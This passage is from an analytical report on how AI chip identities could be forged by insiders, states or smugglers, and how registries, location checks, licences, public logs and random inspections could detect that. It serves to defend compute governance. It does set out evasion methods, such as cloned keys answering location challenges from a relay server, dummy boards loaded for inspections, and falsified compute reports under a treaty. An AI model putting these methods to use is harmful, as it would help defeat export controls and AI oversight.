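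Recruiting an employee is probably the most realistic route for a government with no authority over the factory. China's government, for example, has none over a test house in Miaoli County, Taiwan. Stealing Taiwan's most important chip technology for a foreign power carries up to 12 years in prison. But the insider theft at TSMC went on for about two years, and it benefited only an equipment supplier, not a government. British spies didn't need any employee's consent to copy SIM keys that were being sent to phone companies.

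China's legal authority over NVIDIA's suppliers is most direct at the last steps. Lenovo, a Chinese company, builds Vera Rubin servers, and Foxconn has very large factories in China. But these steps are the least useful for forgery, because a board maker normally can't clone the chips it receives.

### Seizure in a war

If China occupied all or part of Taiwan, the occupiers could within a few days take much of what a forger needs. TSMC would have the layouts of the chips then in production, including any secret values that all chips of a design share. The test houses would have testers, logs and dies not yet enrolled. Staff who knew the HSM passwords might be there too.

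HSMs are meant to erase their keys when somebody tries to open them, but occupiers with the passwords could still use an HSM to produce signatures as usual. An owner with enough warning could destroy or move the keys. Keeping the CA outside Taiwan, with a connection its owner can cut, would be safer than relying on someone to destroy an HSM during an invasion.

An invasion would be public, unlike a bribe, so designers could immediately stop accepting new certificates from the island. But they couldn't trust the date on a certificate, since whoever holds the signing key can write any date. They would need a copy of the enrollment record made before the invasion and stored elsewhere. The published fingerprint that Cankaya proposes for TSMC's records would also work, because verifiers could reject any chip that wasn't on the earlier list.

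Without such a list, the only options would be to accept forged chips or to revoke a CA that had also certified millions of genuine ones. This is a strong argument for adding sites outside Taiwan, even if having ten sites instead of two makes theft easier.

### The H20 dispute

 

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a weakened GPU the company had designed for the Chinese market to satisfy American export rules. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could track their users' location or be disabled remotely. CSIS notes that the summons came only weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on selling H20s to China. Two months before the summons, a senator had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

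NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the accusation in a blog post that August. He wrote that NVIDIA's chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, which the NSA promoted for encryption in the 1990s. Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies were each to keep half of a copy. According to CSIS, foreign companies responded by advertising products without such a feature.

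The Clipper chip is a useful precedent for provisioning, because the US government planned to copy every device key when the factory programmed the chip. It announced the plan, which drew protests. A government that copied keys secretly would get the same access without that opposition.

No public evidence shows that the H20 had a back door. But NVIDIA's denial was about ways to access or control a chip, and a government can forge a chip's identity without a way to do either.

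### A government with power over the designer

If the American government persuaded or ordered NVIDIA to create a false GPU, NVIDIA's certificate authority would certify a public key supplied by an official, and NVIDIA would add the key to its enrollment record. The false GPU would pass certificate and revocation checks and a search of the record. Nobody would have to alter a mask, bribe a tester or enter a factory, and taking real chips apart would not reveal the forgery.

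Impersonating chip 4471 would take a little more work. If 4471 generated its own secret, or if NVIDIA has destroyed every copy of that secret, NVIDIA can't hand over the chip's private key. But NVIDIA's CA could certify a different key under 4471's serial number, and NVIDIA could change the enrollment record to match. A thief with the CA's key could also certify a different key. After NVIDIA changed the record, the real 4471 would fail the same check, unless NVIDIA's online service gave different answers to different verifiers. A verifier that had saved 4471's original public key would notice the change.

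As the designer, NVIDIA could also sign firmware that reports false information and list it among the approved versions. The identity of 4471 would still be genuine, but its attestations would no longer be reliable.

Export controls also bring chips within the US government's physical reach. A licence granted in February 2026 for small sales of H200 GPUs to China requires the chips to be inspected in the United States before NVIDIA ships them to customers. NVIDIA had earned nothing from these sales by the time of its annual report. There is no sign that the inspectors would do anything beyond inspecting the chips, but the NSA's past interception of Cisco equipment gives Chinese buyers reason to worry.

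The United States has little reason to forge NVIDIA's identities under its own export rules, because it would be deceiving itself. China has a reason, but it has no authority over NVIDIA's CA, so it would have to work through a factory, an employee or a thief. Under an agreement that limited both countries, American inspectors would also be checking Huawei's chips, and China has authority over Huawei and the Chinese companies that make and test chips for it. Chinese inspectors would face the same difficulty with NVIDIA. Each side could protect itself by recording the other's chips in its own register at the first inspection, but it would still need evidence that the device answering its checks was a real accelerator.

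## What would forged identities be worth under AI chip rules, and how would they be caught?

Chip smugglers don't currently need to forge chip identities. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US export control bureau cannot reliably tell where a chip ends up after its first export. In one deal reported by Bloomberg, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Stricter rules would give cheats a reason to forge identities, but most of those rules would also leave easier ways to cheat.

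### Location checks

The most promising location checks measure delay. A trusted landmark server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the key that signed the answer is at most 750 kilometres from the server.

Suppose 4471 should be in Oslo, but a smuggler has taken it to Beijing, about 7,000 kilometres away. An answer relayed from Beijing would take at least 47 milliseconds and fail the check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that operators can route location signals through proxy networks. A proxy can hide an internet address, but it adds delay, so it can only make a chip seem further from the landmark.

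A smuggler can get around this with a cloned key, by leaving a cheap computer in Oslo that holds 4471's key and answers on time. A minted identity would not help, because the regulator expects an answer from 4471's own key. The smuggler needs one cloned key for each missing chip, or about 8,000 for a shipment like the one to Russia. One small server could hold them all. If a corrupt test operator charged $1,000 a key, the keys would cost $8 million, less than 3% of the shipment's value.

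There are simpler ways to cheat than forging an identity. An operator can disconnect a chip and report it broken, and the regulator then has to send somebody to inspect it. A front company can also keep its chips in Singapore, where they pass every check, and let a customer in China use them over the internet.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends location signals backed by physical inspections. It says they should produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. The cost should be manageable. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a lower estimate of under $1 million over several years.

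### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

On 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, backed the bills on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reports. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

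The version of the Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that location signals are only one of the permitted mechanisms and that periodic audits or inventories could be enough. If Commerce chose inventories, a smuggler would falsify the inventory and have no use for a stolen key. The bill would also require companies to report evidence of spoofing or tampering. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes.

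The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that NVIDIA's processors already contain the key that location checks would need. If so, trusting the checks would require trusting the factory step that put the key there.

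NVIDIA also has its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Customers use it to monitor their chips across data centres, and it can indicate which country the chips are in. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States so that the American government could audit them. NVIDIA has declined to explain whether the software could prevent smuggling. If each GPU doesn't sign its own report, a dishonest neocloud could alter the reports on its own computers without forging any chip's identity.

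### Registries

A chip registry would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. The House text allows Commerce to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, but doesn't require it to.

The easiest way to cheat a registry is to keep a chip out of it, either by overproducing or by falsely reporting a working chip as scrap. The owner of a registered chip can falsely claim that it broke and was thrown away, unless the registry's rules require owners to show the remains.

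Clones become useful when inspectors compare the registry with the machines. If an inspector asks to see chip 4471 and it is in Beijing, the operator needs a board that looks right and answers as 4471. An operator who has diverted 8,000 chips needs all 8,000 of their keys but perhaps only a few dummy boards, because with some warning, staff could load a dummy with the key of whichever chip the inspector had chosen.

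A minted identity makes a chip from an extra wafer appear to have a legitimate origin, so its owner can sell it openly or rent it to customers who check attestations. The forger needs a separate identity for each chip and has to get each one into the registry.

### Licences that unlock chips

Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Ansari describes one possible scheme, from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU's performance falls to 1% of normal when its licence expires.

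A clone on a laptop is useless here because a laptop can't do an accelerator's work. This kind of cheating requires real accelerators that share an identity. If a factory had written 4471's secret into ten other accelerators, a licence for 4471 might unlock all eleven, and one identity could in principle serve a whole batch.

Petrie's proposal for embedded off-switches makes this harder. Each security block on the chip generates a random number, and the next licence is valid only for that number. Eleven accelerators would therefore have to send eleven sets of requests, and the licensing authority would see 4471 using licences at eleven times the normal rate. If the random number generators were sabotaged to repeat their numbers, the accelerators could share licences again.

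The authority's signing key would be worth more to a thief than any number of device keys, because the thief could use it to license every chip. In Petrie's design, the masks print the authority's public key into the chip's read-only memory. A foundry could print its own public key there instead and issue its own licences. It would have to do this only on extra wafers, because the altered chips would reject genuine licences.

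### Reports under a treaty

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of AI training runs, and every declared accelerator signs reports of how much computation it has done. A state could break the agreement by using an ordinary computer with cloned keys to sign reports of light work while the real accelerators train a model. Minted identities would also work if the other side had no independent list of the chips.

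Hiding a training run would take far more false identities than smuggling chips. Developers typically train leading models on more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, so a state would need about that many false identities to hide a whole run. It would also have to explain its electricity use, because 100,000 H100s drawing up to 700 watts each can use 70 megawatts before cooling. Ansari notes that power readings can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. But they would contradict a report that the chips were nearly idle.

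False identities are worth most to a state whose chips have already been counted, because inspectors expect a report from each one. A state that can obtain 100,000 unregistered chips and hide them in an undeclared data centre avoids the reports altogether, so it has no need to forge anything.

### What a smuggler and a state can each do

Ansari divides the likely attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid licence fees would mostly attack software. Well-funded criminals could also buy equipment to disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but even a state would struggle to do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari therefore thinks the more serious threat from a state is a back door added during design, fabrication or packaging.

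A smuggler has to make a profit and needs the keys of particular chips, usually soon after buying the chips. A state that hosts or controls a factory can collect keys from whole production runs and keep them for years. It may also be able to change the records that would expose the theft.

Ansari proposes that cheating should cost companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and that a state's attack on its own chips should leave evidence. This standard is more modest than tamper-proof hardware, because no chip can withstand every laboratory's attacks. It is modeled on the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can't stop a government from diverting uranium but have a good chance of detecting it.

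That standard suits attacks on finished chips better than attacks during provisioning, because a package is hard to open and close again without leaving marks. A tester that copies chip 4471's key leaves no mark on the chip, and a minted identity has no chip to examine. Ansari also counts inconsistencies in a registry as evidence, and they may be the only evidence against a dishonest factory.

### FlexHEG

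Petrie and colleagues have proposed hardware that rival states could both trust, called FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"). In the design Ansari describes, a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that enter or leave the AI chip. It can count operations, keep hashes of the training data and enforce licences that need approval from a majority of a group of governments. If its sensors detect a break-in, it erases its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

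Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor from open-source parts such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that every government can inspect the design. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say strong physical security could take several years and early versions may have to compromise on it.

The US and Chinese governments could both read an open design, but they would still have to find out whether the foundry had built it faithfully and whether anyone had copied the key before the enclosure was sealed. The published provisioning flows for OpenTitan and Caliptra both rely on somebody in the factory being honest. Each government could supply part of the secret during provisioning, so neither knew the whole key. They could also take apart a random sample of finished units before putting the rest into service.

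### Comparing answers from different places

Each type of false identity leaves different evidence.

| False identity | Answers from two places | Production counts | Public certificate log | Inspection of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned key on an ordinary computer | Exposes it if the original also answers | No discrepancy | Nothing unusual | Exposes it |
| Cloned key in a genuine extra die | Exposes it if the original also answers | Too many dies | Nothing unusual | Probably misses it |
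| Minted identity without a chip | Nothing unusual | Too many certificates | Exposes it if the forger hasn't logged it | Exposes it |
| Genuine part on other hardware | Nothing unusual | May match | Nothing unusual | A demanding workload or a teardown may expose it |
| Chip missing from the records | Nothing unusual | Too many dies | Exposes it if somebody finds the chip | Exposes it if inspectors can reach it |

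If a device in Oslo answers a check using chip 4471's key, and a device in Beijing does the same one second later, at least two devices have the key. But a cloud customer, NVIDIA and an export regulator could each check 4471 and find one apparently valid chip. They would see the conflict only if they combined their logs.

A careful smuggler would never let the original chip answer a location check. The original can train models in Beijing without contacting any verifier, while its clone in Oslo answers every challenge. Licences would make this much harder, because the chip in Beijing would have to request a new licence under the same identity that the clone was using in Oslo. Location checks and licences therefore protect better together than either does alone.

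### Counting wafers, dies and certificates

Suppose a foundry processes 25,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 1.5 million dies, and two thirds of them work. That makes a million chips, so the certificate authority (CA) should have certified about a million. A forger who added 100,000 more would be easy to notice.

Small frauds are harder to detect. If inspectors know the number of working dies only to within 5%, up to 50,000 chips could be unaccounted for. That is enough for half of a 100,000-chip training cluster, and at the prices in the Russian deal the chips would be worth nearly $1.9 billion. If the uncertainty is instead five percentage points of yield, which is easy to confuse with 5% of output, the gap grows to 75,000 chips.

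Inspectors can avoid estimating the yield by accounting for all 1.5 million dies. Every die would have to appear in a shipped product or a box of returned scrap. Inspectors would have to handle half a million dead dies, and they would not detect wafers that the foundry never declared. Companies used to deal with that problem by sending employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The method is expensive, and the watchers can be corrupt.

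Memory sales provide a separate way to count GPUs. Each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of memory, which come from other companies, so 50,000 hidden GPUs would need 400,000 stacks. To hide the GPUs, the cheat would also have to falsify those companies' sales figures or find another supply of memory.

### Public logs

Certificate Transparency already defends websites against improperly issued certificates. Certificate authorities record what they issue in public logs whose entries can't be changed or removed. Cankaya notes that more than 2.5 billion certificates have been logged since 2013 and that the Chrome browser requires website certificates to be logged.

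A chipmaker could do the same and tell verifiers to reject any device certificate that isn't in the log. A thief with the CA's key would then have to log each forged certificate for verifiers to accept it. If the thief certified a laptop's key under 4471's serial number, the log would contain two certificates for one chip.

The log works less well for chips than for websites. Google can recognise a certificate for google.com that it didn't request, but a chip that doesn't exist has no owner to notice a forged certificate. Somebody would have to compare the number of certificates in the log with the number of chips produced. The log also doesn't expose a clone, because a clone uses a certificate that is already in the log.

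### Cankaya's proposal for TSMC

Cankaya wants TSMC to protect its list of electronic chip IDs (ECIDs) in a similar way. Whenever TSMC added a batch of chips, it would publish only the new top hash of its Merkle tree. It could keep the size of each batch secret and show the entries to cleared inspectors later. Such a list would be attractive for a treaty because neither the United States nor China would have written it. Cankaya has no confirmation from TSMC that the list exists and infers it from the industry's use of ECIDs, but it would be surprising if TSMC kept none.

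An inspector can read an ECID through the test pins on the circuit board with a cheap adapter, without opening the package. Somebody who wanted to disguise chip 4471 could burn more fuses to corrupt its ECID. To change the ECID to a number of their choice, they would have to open the package and edit the circuit with an ion beam.

The published hash would expose later edits to the list, but not an entry that was false or missing from the beginning. Cankaya answers that somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC without anyone noticing. That is a good argument for publishing the hash of the existing records now. The argument is weaker for future chips, because a location law is close and some governments have begun to discuss limits on AI. Still, leaving a chip off the list is risky for TSMC, because if inspectors ever found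 the chip, its absence from the list would be evidence against the company.

The proposal also doesn't stop a small programmable chip, connected to the test pins of a dummy board, from reporting 4471's ECID. To catch this, inspectors would need a list that links each ECID to a public key, so that they could ask the chip to sign something and check the signature. TSMC may not know the public key, because a test house may create the identity after the die has left the foundry. The chip designer could instead publish a second hash, of a list that pairs each ECID with its public key.

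### Inspecting a random sample

If a fraction *p* of the devices are false and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one false device is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of a country's devices have false identities and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, the same as for chips from altered masks. That chance barely depends on whether the country has 100,000 devices or ten million.

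This assumes that inspectors recognise every fake they inspect. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and they need about 600 inspections to get back to 95%. A cheat can also use fewer fakes. If 0.1% are false, 300 inspections have only a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

A demanding workload will expose a dummy board if inspectors make sure the device in front of them is doing the work. It won't expose a genuine extra die that has 4471's key, and taking that die apart may not help, since it was made from the same masks as the real 4471. To catch this kind of fake, inspectors depend on the counts and on detecting the original as well.

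Inspectors should sample in two ways, as warehouse auditors do. They can find missing chips by picking serial numbers from the registry and asking to see those chips, and unregistered chips by picking machines from the racks and looking them up in the registry.

The operator also mustn't know when an inspection is coming. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the House text's description of audits, because an operator with notice can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The operator could also borrow accelerators from another site to fill the gaps. CSET would use inspections mainly to follow up leads from location signals, but a good clone produces no lead because it answers correctly and on time. Some inspections therefore need to be random. Even random inspections cover only buildings that inspectors know about and have permission to enter.
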